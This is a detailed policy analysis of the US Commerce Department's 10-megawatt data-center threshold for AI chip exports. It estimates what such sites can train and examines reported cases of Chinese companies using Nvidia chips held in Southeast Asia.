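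A site also has to deliver enough power to each rack and remove the heat. A rack of four H100 servers needs about 41 kilowatts, and a Vera Rubin rack needs more than five times that and relies entirely on liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reported plans for racks of up to 600 kilowatts in 2027, so 16 of them would use almost all of a 10-megawatt IT load. An old building full of web servers might have plenty of power but still need a refit to run any of these racks. A seller should therefore check cooling and power per rack as well as total megawatts.

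### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compared computing per watt across leading AI chips. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI counted only 16-bit operations, so the trend excludes gains from switching to shorter number formats. The H100 performed up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, and the most efficient chip, made by Meta, performed 2.1 trillion.

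Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview updated in 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. The table above shows similar growth, although it includes whole servers and uses TPP. The 3.5-fold increase from the H100 in 2022 to Vera Rubin in 2026 is about 37% a year.

If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the computing that needed 10 megawatts when BIS published its guidance in May 2025 will need about 5 megawatts in May 2027 and 2.6 in May 2029. These figures apply only to sites that buy the newest chips, because chips already installed don't become more efficient.

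The effect can be large even within a single site. The 12-megawatt site in the earlier example had 7 megawatts available for AI servers. The 4,000 H100s ordered for it use 5.1 megawatts and have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million. By 2026, the remaining 1.9 megawatts could run eight Vera Rubin racks with a combined TPP of 80 million, provided the site could cool them. A seller who approved the first order assuming the site was nearly full would have missed more than half of its potential computing power.

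### Why use megawatts at all

Pilz and Heim rely on megawatts because operators rarely publish performance figures. Floor area, the other proxy they consider, has similar problems. Operators fill their space to different degrees, and a published area may refer to the whole campus, the building or only the rooms that can hold servers.

They also describe three limits of using megawatts as a proxy for computing capacity. Hardware does more computing per watt with each generation. Hardware efficiency also varies between data centers, so two sites with equal power can differ in how much computing they can do. Finally, a site's total power includes cooling and spare capacity, and the hardware usually draws less than its maximum.

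In the calculations above, confusing contracted capacity with IT load changes the number of H100s by a factor of about 2.6. Not knowing which chips a site has matters more, since 10 megawatts of Vera Rubin racks has nearly seven times the aggregate TPP of the A100s in Leonardo. Newer chips widen this range each year for as long as the old machines stay in use.

The error is even larger if a site has no AI hardware. Smith and colleagues estimate that in 2024 only about 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centers contained AI chips or similar accelerators. A site that uses all 10 megawatts for web hosting has no advanced chips, so their aggregate TPP is zero. Its operator could install some later, so the site's capacity still matters.

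Even so, the first premise of BIS's reasoning holds up as a claim about what a site could run. A site with 10 megawatts of usable power and suitable cooling can run thousands of advanced chips of any recent generation. Megawatts are therefore adequate for deciding whom to question, but too crude for estimating how much computing a site has.

An exporter knows the model and number of the chips it is selling, so it can calculate the aggregate TPP of its own order exactly rather than estimate it from megawatts. It should ask for the site's power figure to estimate everything else, such as chips from other suppliers and room for later purchases.

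### What happens to a fixed threshold

One objection to a fixed 10-megawatt threshold is that it becomes more lenient with each new generation of chips, because a site just below it can do more computing.

BIS could lower the threshold, since guidance is easy to change. To keep pace with efficiency gains, it would have to halve the threshold about every two years. But BIS never explained how much computing the 10 megawatts was meant to represent, so it is hard to say how much a revised threshold should represent. Each reduction would also cover more ordinary data centers that have nothing to do with AI.

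Another reply, that a fixed threshold grows stricter as chips improve, is true of thresholds in computing power but not of those in megawatts. For example, exceeding the limit of 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule takes 758 H100s but only 223 B300s, so the power needed to reach it has fallen from almost 1 megawatt to about 0.4. The 10-megawatt threshold applies to more sites as the industry builds larger ones, and in that sense it becomes more burdensome, but the sites that remain below it can do more computing than before.

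Whether a threshold should tighten depends on what regulators are trying to prevent. If a certain amount of computing is enough to train a dangerous model, fitting it into a smaller building does not make it safer, and it probably becomes more dangerous over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a threshold has to fall to keep covering it. A fixed limit on computing power is therefore better than a fixed limit in megawatts, but still too lenient in the long run.

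If the aim is instead to stop covered companies from keeping up with the leading developers, a tightening limit could do more harm than good. According to Epoch AI, the record for the IT power of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. With efficiency also improving 40% a year, the computing power of the largest site grows about 3.2-fold a year, while that of a 10-megawatt site with the newest chips grows only 1.4-fold and so falls further behind. A limit fixed in computing power would increasingly apply to hospitals, universities and small firms that buy a few racks, without doing much more to slow a serious competitor.

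BIS's stated concern in the guidance, that training may support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, is closer to the first aim, because a model can help design a missile without being among the best in the world. A threshold that allows 40% more computing each year addresses that concern less well over time, though how much this matters depends on what a 10-megawatt site can already train.

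## What a 10-megawatt data center can train

In three months, 10 megawatts of H100s can do about as much computing as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The largest training run known today took about twenty times as much. Whether the second premise holds, that many chips can train capable models, therefore depends on how capable a model must be to support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

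### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model. It is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum, and utilization is the share of it that a training run achieves. Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same relation to estimate the cost of training runs, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic for H100-class chips.

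Ten megawatts of IT load can run about 7,800 H100s. At 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they perform:

7,800 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The same power can run about 5,500 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in liquid-cooled racks. Each performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so they would perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The result is similar using figures from a real site. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power at about 946 megawatts, so it has roughly 1,600 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt data center would perform 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

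Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in the same time, but those would be 4-bit operations, each of which does much less than a 16-bit one.

The next table changes one or more assumptions at a time.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Base case: 7,800 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilization, 90 days | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 15% utilization | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.8 × 10^25 |
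| 30 days | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| 270 days | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 6,000 H100s (10 MW of facility power) | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 5,500 GB200s | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| H100s, 15% utilization, 30 days | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GB200s, 8-bit arithmetic, 270 days | 2.3 × 10^26 |

The worst and best cases differ by a factor of almost 80 at the same power. Utilization is the hardest input to know from outside. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has the same peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. The 40% in the base case is therefore somewhat high for a Chinese developer's older hardware. Slow links make a large run take longer but don't rule it out.

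Training compute depends on numerical precision because a FLOP count treats 8-bit and 16-bit multiplications equally. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its training compute doubles, but its TPP stays the same because BIS weights TPP by bit length.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, roughly because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods. That makes 270 days a fair upper bound on the length of a run.

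### Known models and legal thresholds

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures for named models are estimates. When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training text, a standard estimate of the training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

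For example, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger of two new Chinese models, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures leave out later stages of training.

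The other estimates below come from Epoch AI, except for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists separately as the largest known training run. The last two columns use 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10 MW of H100s | Time on 10 MW of GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 11 days | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 36 days | 23 days |
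| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 79 days | 49 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 143 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 240 days | 150 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |

Epoch AI has high confidence in its estimates for Llama 3.1 and Grok-3 but calls the one for Opus 4 speculative. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known training compute. There are only guesses for the strongest models of 2026. Outside observers have suggested about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, based on how much hardware the company had. A 10-megawatt site of H100s would need ten years to do that much computation.

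The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and BIS used 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Rule to decide which models' weights (their trained parameters) needed an export license. Ten megawatts of H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 38 days and 10^26 in just over a year. Ten megawatts of GB200s would take 23 days and about eight months, respectively.

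If BIS still had 10^26 in mind in May 2025, four months after it published the Diffusion Rule, 10 megawatts was a plausible threshold, because a site of that size with the newest racks could only just reach 10^26 within the longest sensible training run. But nothing in the guidance indicates that BIS did this calculation.

### Far below the frontier

The largest AI data centers are about a hundred times BIS's 10-megawatt threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for November 2026 put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than Colossus 2 or OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which has 824. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site under construction in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will have at least 100 megawatts when complete, though it includes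 smaller ones outside the United States. At the same utilization, Colossus 2 could complete the base case's 90-day training run in about eleven hours.

The gap keeps widening, as the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

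A developer also needs much more computing than its final training run takes, because it runs experiments, generates data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development. They put the share at 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A company that did all this work on one 10-megawatt site would have about 83 days a year for final runs at MiniMax's ratio, close to the 90 in the base case, but only 35 at OpenAI's.

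If export controls are meant to stop Chinese developers from matching the best American models, a single 10-megawatt site is a minor concern, because it cannot train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in any reasonable time. A seller who spends a week investigating such a site might do more good investigating a 200-megawatt one.

This argument has two weak points. A company doesn't have to do all its work at one foreign site. It can run its experiments at home and rent foreign chips for the final run, or split a run among several sites. More training compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger initial training. One suspected reason is that Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in method.

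### What Chinese developers have done with less

Chinese companies have trained strong models on hardware that 10 megawatts could power. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. A 10-megawatt site with 7,800 H800s could supply those hours in 15 days, and a 1-megawatt site could in five months. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips actually ran, so this comparison needs no assumption about utilization.

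InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot also used H800s for Kimi K2. Even at 15% utilization, 7,800 H800s would need only 30 days for K2's initial training. V4-Pro's would take 97 days if DeepSeek had used the same chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks and was about three to six months behind the leading models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so DeepSeek's estimate for V4-Pro is slightly better than average.

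Spending figures suggest that some companies' entire research programs use about as much computing as a 10-megawatt data center provides. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, all of it on rented chips. At Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent between 5,400 and 10,700 H800s around the clock for a year. One 10-megawatt site could therefore have supplied roughly all the computing MiniMax used to develop its models that year. Z.ai's $216 million would rent 8,200 to 16,400 H800s, and its accounts may leave out hardware it owns.

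Other Chinese projects are much bigger. According to Feedbagel's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*, the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Ten megawatts would give each chip 200 watts, less than a third of what an H100 alone can draw, so Meituan almost certainly used more power than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s.

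Companies with access to such sites may still have a use for 10 megawatts in Malaysia. After studying Chinese job postings, Epoch AI concluded that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the initial training of large models. If so, a foreign site with Nvidia hardware is most useful to them for training, which is the work BIS named in the guidance.

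### Models for military use

BIS believes China's military uses advanced chips for planning and logistics, for autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and for calculations to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Many of these tasks call for specialized models, which have been small so far. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none in biology, audio or game-playing. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, which 10 megawatts of H100s can do in nine hours. This evidence is indirect, because none of these is a weapons model and a military would not publish its training figures. Still, a program that sorts radar signals is unlikely to need more computing to train than GPT-4 did.

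For some uses, being behind the frontier does matter. Attackers who use a model to break into computer networks face defenders who have models too, and a model that is a year behind could be much less effective.

A developer can also avoid most of the training by starting from someone else's model. DeepSeek published V4's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of specialized data. Fine-tuning V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or around seven hours on 7,800 H100s at 15% utilization. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

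DeepSeek made V4 itself partly this way. It first trained a general model, then made separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained one model to imitate them all. Each specialist went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A small data center could train one specialist without training the others.

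However, this kind of work depends less on foreign chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all of DeepSeek-V4's parameters on a Huawei system. According to Epoch AI's study of job postings, Chinese developers generally avoid domestic chips for training but make an exception for such later stages. A military intelligence agency would presumably prefer to do secret work at home if it could. But in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described Chinese developers, especially startups, as short of computing power. A shortage makes extra capacity abroad valuable for any task, if only because it frees chips at home.

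On balance, a 10-megawatt data center is large enough to train the kind of model BIS says it is concerned about. But the same evidence suggests that the threshold is too high to separate dangerous sites from safe ones. If a 1-megawatt site could train DeepSeek-V3 in five months, sites well below 10 megawatts can also train capable models.

### Falling compute requirements

The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, as developers find better model designs, data and training methods. V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, although its initial training took less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

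Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable.

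Even the low estimate, a 3-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, matters for a fixed threshold. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed falls 4.2-fold a year. Training that took 10 megawatts in May 2025 would then take about 570 kilowatts in May 2027. With a 10-fold reduction, it would take about 50 kilowatts, less than half of what a single GB200 rack draws. Barnett argues that compute thresholds would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model.

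These rates may not continue unchanged. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the past gains to very few changes. The switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains also depended on scale. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 levels, while all the changes together cut it by a factor of only about 8 in very small experiments. Such progress comes in jumps, so a threshold could remain suitable for some time and then suddenly become much too lenient. A 10-megawatt site is large enough to benefit fully, since its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the 1.3 × 10^22 that the paper used for 2023.

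Some of the apparent efficiency also comes from another company's computing. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. MiniMax's total does not include the computing that went into Claude. It is therefore doubtful that a developer cut off from stronger models could do as well with as little computing, but a developer with access to them needs even less hardware of its own.

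### Running models as well as training them

A footnote in the guidance defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Fine-tuning fits that definition, and reinforcement learning probably does too. Inference, or running a finished model, does not fit because it leaves the model unchanged. The warning about large sites mentions only training, so it gives a seller no reason to look more closely at a 50-megawatt site that runs finished models for Chinese customers.

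This omission was already notable in 2025, when OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Since then, demand for tokens appears to have grown much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One cause is that current models often perform better when they work on a problem for longer. Another is the spread of agents, which carry out long tasks by running a model repeatedly.

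The boundary between training and inference is especially unclear in reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. Denain and Wu assume only 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning because inference uses chips less efficiently. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that Moonshot used 51 million isolated virtual machines to train its 2026 model Kimi K3 to act as an agent. A company could generate the attempts at a site in one country and update the model in another. The first site would be doing only inference, even though the training depended on its output.

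The same applies to training data. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 9.8 × 10^10 for V4-Pro. At 5% utilization, 7,800 H100s could therefore produce nearly 4 million tokens a second, though fewer if requests involve long texts. In 97 days they would produce 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Alternatively, they could run almost 80,000 agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. Barnett worries particularly about models that can do AI research, since enough copies could find better training methods through inference alone.

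FLOP are a poor measure of inference capacity, which often depends more on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index to compare hardware on that basis. Megawatts are no better a guide to a site's inference capacity than to its training capacity.

BIS also could not solve the problem by adding "inference" to the sentence about 10 megawatts. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, and that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte. Two H100 servers have enough memory for that and draw about 20 kilowatts, a five-hundredth of the threshold. An intelligence agency that wants to run a few copies of a finished model to read intercepted messages therefore doesn't need a large data center, at home or abroad.

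## How companies in countries of concern use chips held abroad

Chinese companies get a substantial share of their computing power from data centers outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the share would reach about 24% by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. So the third premise of the argument for a power threshold, that sites abroad can serve covered companies, is true. But a site's size is only weak evidence of who uses it. One of the best-documented Chinese customers rented a cluster that needs only about 6 megawatts, and one very large site replaced a suspect tenant with an American one without changing its power supply.

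### Four routes to the chips

The simplest route is diversion, in which a buyer orders chips for a permitted destination and then ships them on to China. This was illegal without a license long before November 2026, so disputes about diversion usually concern the facts rather than the law. The scheme depends on deceiving the seller, who may notice very little. In Singapore, for example, a Chinese citizen faces charges of making false statements to the server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it would end up, as Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* reports. Sellers can also check after delivery, as Nvidia did in 2024 when it asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune (2025).

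A covered company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. A subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China is itself a covered company, so sales to it have required a license since November 2023, although exporters were unsure of this for a year after May 2025. Chinese companies may still own data centers abroad and fill them with ordinary servers. Alibaba Cloud has six data centers in Malaysia, but this alone doesn't show that it owns advanced chips there. A seller can usually find a buyer's parent company in corporate registers. A buyer that has no Chinese shareholders but depends on Chinese money is harder to classify, because the 2023 control refers to headquarters and parent companies, not lenders.

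A covered company that rents chips from an independent provider doesn't buy any itself. The provider buys chips for its own business and rents them to various customers, some of them Chinese. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other providers. In December 2025, Benzinga (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Tencent was renting Nvidia's B200 chips near Osaka from Datasection, a Japanese firm that had moved into AI from marketing services the year before.

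This kind of rental appeared to be lawful before November 2026 because the 2023 control applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but, as National Law Review points out, did not specify whether renting counted. A seller could identify the provider, but not a customer who signed up months after delivery. In the Osaka case, a seller following the May 2025 guidance also had less reason to check, because Japan is in Country Group A:1.

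Rental through an intermediary is closer to a purchase, because the provider buys the chips for a particular covered company that has already promised to rent them. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, summarizes the newspaper's account of how Alibaba did this. Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a regional provider, which would use that commitment to raise money from investors, buy Nvidia chips and arrange for a data center to house them. Alibaba and its own customers would then use the chips remotely.

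The legal dispute is sharpest over these deals. The covered company often uses most of the capacity, and BIS now says the 2023 control already required a license in that situation. The November 2026 rule adds a limit that can apply to either kind of rental. A seller is more likely to notice that a buyer is an intermediary than that an independent provider has a Chinese customer, because an intermediary's order may be far too large for its existing business and the future user may take part in the negotiations.

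Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad without a network connection to China. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government was checking such reports in June, according to Fortune (2025). Blocking network traffic from China would not have stopped the engineers if they did what the newspaper described.

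### INF Tech's racks in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,304 Nvidia chips at a site in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The chips are in 32 GB200 racks that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought for about $100 million and installed by October 2025.

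The seller was Aivres, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Sources told the newspaper that Aivres also found the customer, and that Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF Tech signed. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that a Chinese server maker, Inspur, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

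Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal, and none of the three organizations, INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan, was on the Entity List. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments.

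In Nvidia's standard GB200 design, 32 racks have an IT load of 4.8 megawatts, which requires about 6.2 megawatts of facility power at an overhead ratio of 1.3. A site with only these racks would be well below the 10-megawatt threshold. Yet at 40% utilization, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three-quarters of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Their aggregate TPP of 83 million is about seven times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

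If the reporting is accurate, Aivres did not need a power figure to know that INF Tech, a Chinese company, would use the chips, because Aivres had introduced it to the buyer. Aivres could not easily know what INF Tech would do with them. Health and finance models have no obvious connection to weapons, but some critics of the deal object that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. That objection would apply to every Chinese customer, so it supports a control on all covered companies but does not help a seller identify the dangerous ones.

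### ByteDance's capacity in Malaysia

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies these as GB200 racks with roughly 36,000 chips. Aolani would own and operate them, and Aivres would again supply them. According to Reuters' summary of the report, ByteDance wanted the capacity for research outside China and for its growing number of AI customers worldwide. The Decoder mentions parallel talks about more chips in Indonesia.

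The project would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million. At the prices in these reports, $100 million buys 20 to 32 racks, which need 3 to 5 megawatts. The new racks would need 75 megawatts of IT load, or almost 100 with cooling. A seller would therefore have put Aolani below the 10-megawatt threshold based on its existing hardware, but far above it based on the order. The order was also 25 times the value of that hardware, so any seller should ask who had promised to pay for it.

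Aolani told Reuters that it followed the export rules. Nvidia said that ByteDance could lawfully use such a cluster if Aolani built it in compliance with US controls. Eight months later, BIS took a different view of rental. If ByteDance used more than half of the data center's computing power, as the size of the order suggests, the chips would have needed a license even under the 2023 control as BIS now reads it.

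### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore compute provider that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). By November 2025 it had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg calculations cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Investigators and journalists have asked whether Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies, whether it is itself Chinese, and whether it sent chips to China.

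There is strong evidence that Megaspeed did business with Alibaba. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion on paper, although that total includes loans, deposits and overlapping transactions. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes deposits and orders worth billions from Apex, Alibaba's procurement subsidiary in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) cites corporate filings showing that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, pledged computer equipment to Apex as security in June 2024.

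Some of the purchases also match Apex's contracts. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists an order by Speedmatrix for 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips and an Apex agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". Speedmatrix also ordered 249 modules with the newer GB300 chips, and Apex agreed to take an additional 44,820 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). That is exactly 180 petaflops per module, close to the 16-bit speed of one 72-chip Blackwell rack. Speedmatrix appears to have ordered the equipment for a particular customer. But Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers had filled, who had used the chips, or whether anyone had obtained any necessary licenses.

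The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the utility company YTL. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, found systems on the site's network that carried Alibaba's name. YTL called the claims "speculative and unsubstantiated" and said it supplies space, electricity, cooling and connections, not computing. If so, YTL knew exactly how much power the site had but would have had no direct business with whoever was using the chips.

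It matters whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, because sales to a covered company would have needed a license regardless of who rented the chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no Chinese shareholders. It also said that Megaspeed's owners ran the company entirely from outside China and that Nvidia had seen no diversion. US investigators were examining Megaspeed's ownership and possible smuggling, and the company's imports did not appear to match the hardware in its known data centers, according to a summary on MEXC of Bloomberg's reporting.

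The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed in November 2026. They said in a joint statement that the original inquiry began in 2024 and that a joint check with Singaporean officials took place in June 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that large shipments to Speedmatrix continued for eight more months, and that Nvidia argued it had the Commerce Department's permission.

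The public evidence of diversion is still incomplete. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, Megaspeed's former head. This is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but Huang's link to the site does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had made inaccurate declarations about servers, but gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

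On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing.

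A seller could have noticed warning signs about Megaspeed without checking its power supply. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found only two employees at its Singapore office on a weekday. The company was new to the business, and its assets had grown about ninetyfold in a year. Checking its power supply might have reassured the seller. Megaspeed's four largest listed orders of H100 and H200 servers total 6,516 machines, which would draw about 66 megawatts before cooling if both types use the same power. A single data center operator in Malaysia had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for the company.

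### Which sites were above the line

The estimates below use the capacity given in the lease or agreement. If only the hardware is known, they use the power of Nvidia's standard GB200 design.

| Case | Hardware or capacity | Estimated power | 10-megawatt line |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 32 racks | 4.8 MW of IT load, 6.2 MW with overhead | Below |
| Aolani before the ByteDance project | About $100 million of hardware | 3 to 5 MW of IT load | Below |
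| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 500 racks | 75 MW of IT load, 98 MW with overhead | Above |
| Megaspeed at Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | Earmarked capacity | 68.4 MW | Above |
| Speedmatrix at DayOne | Leased capacity | 18 MW | Above |
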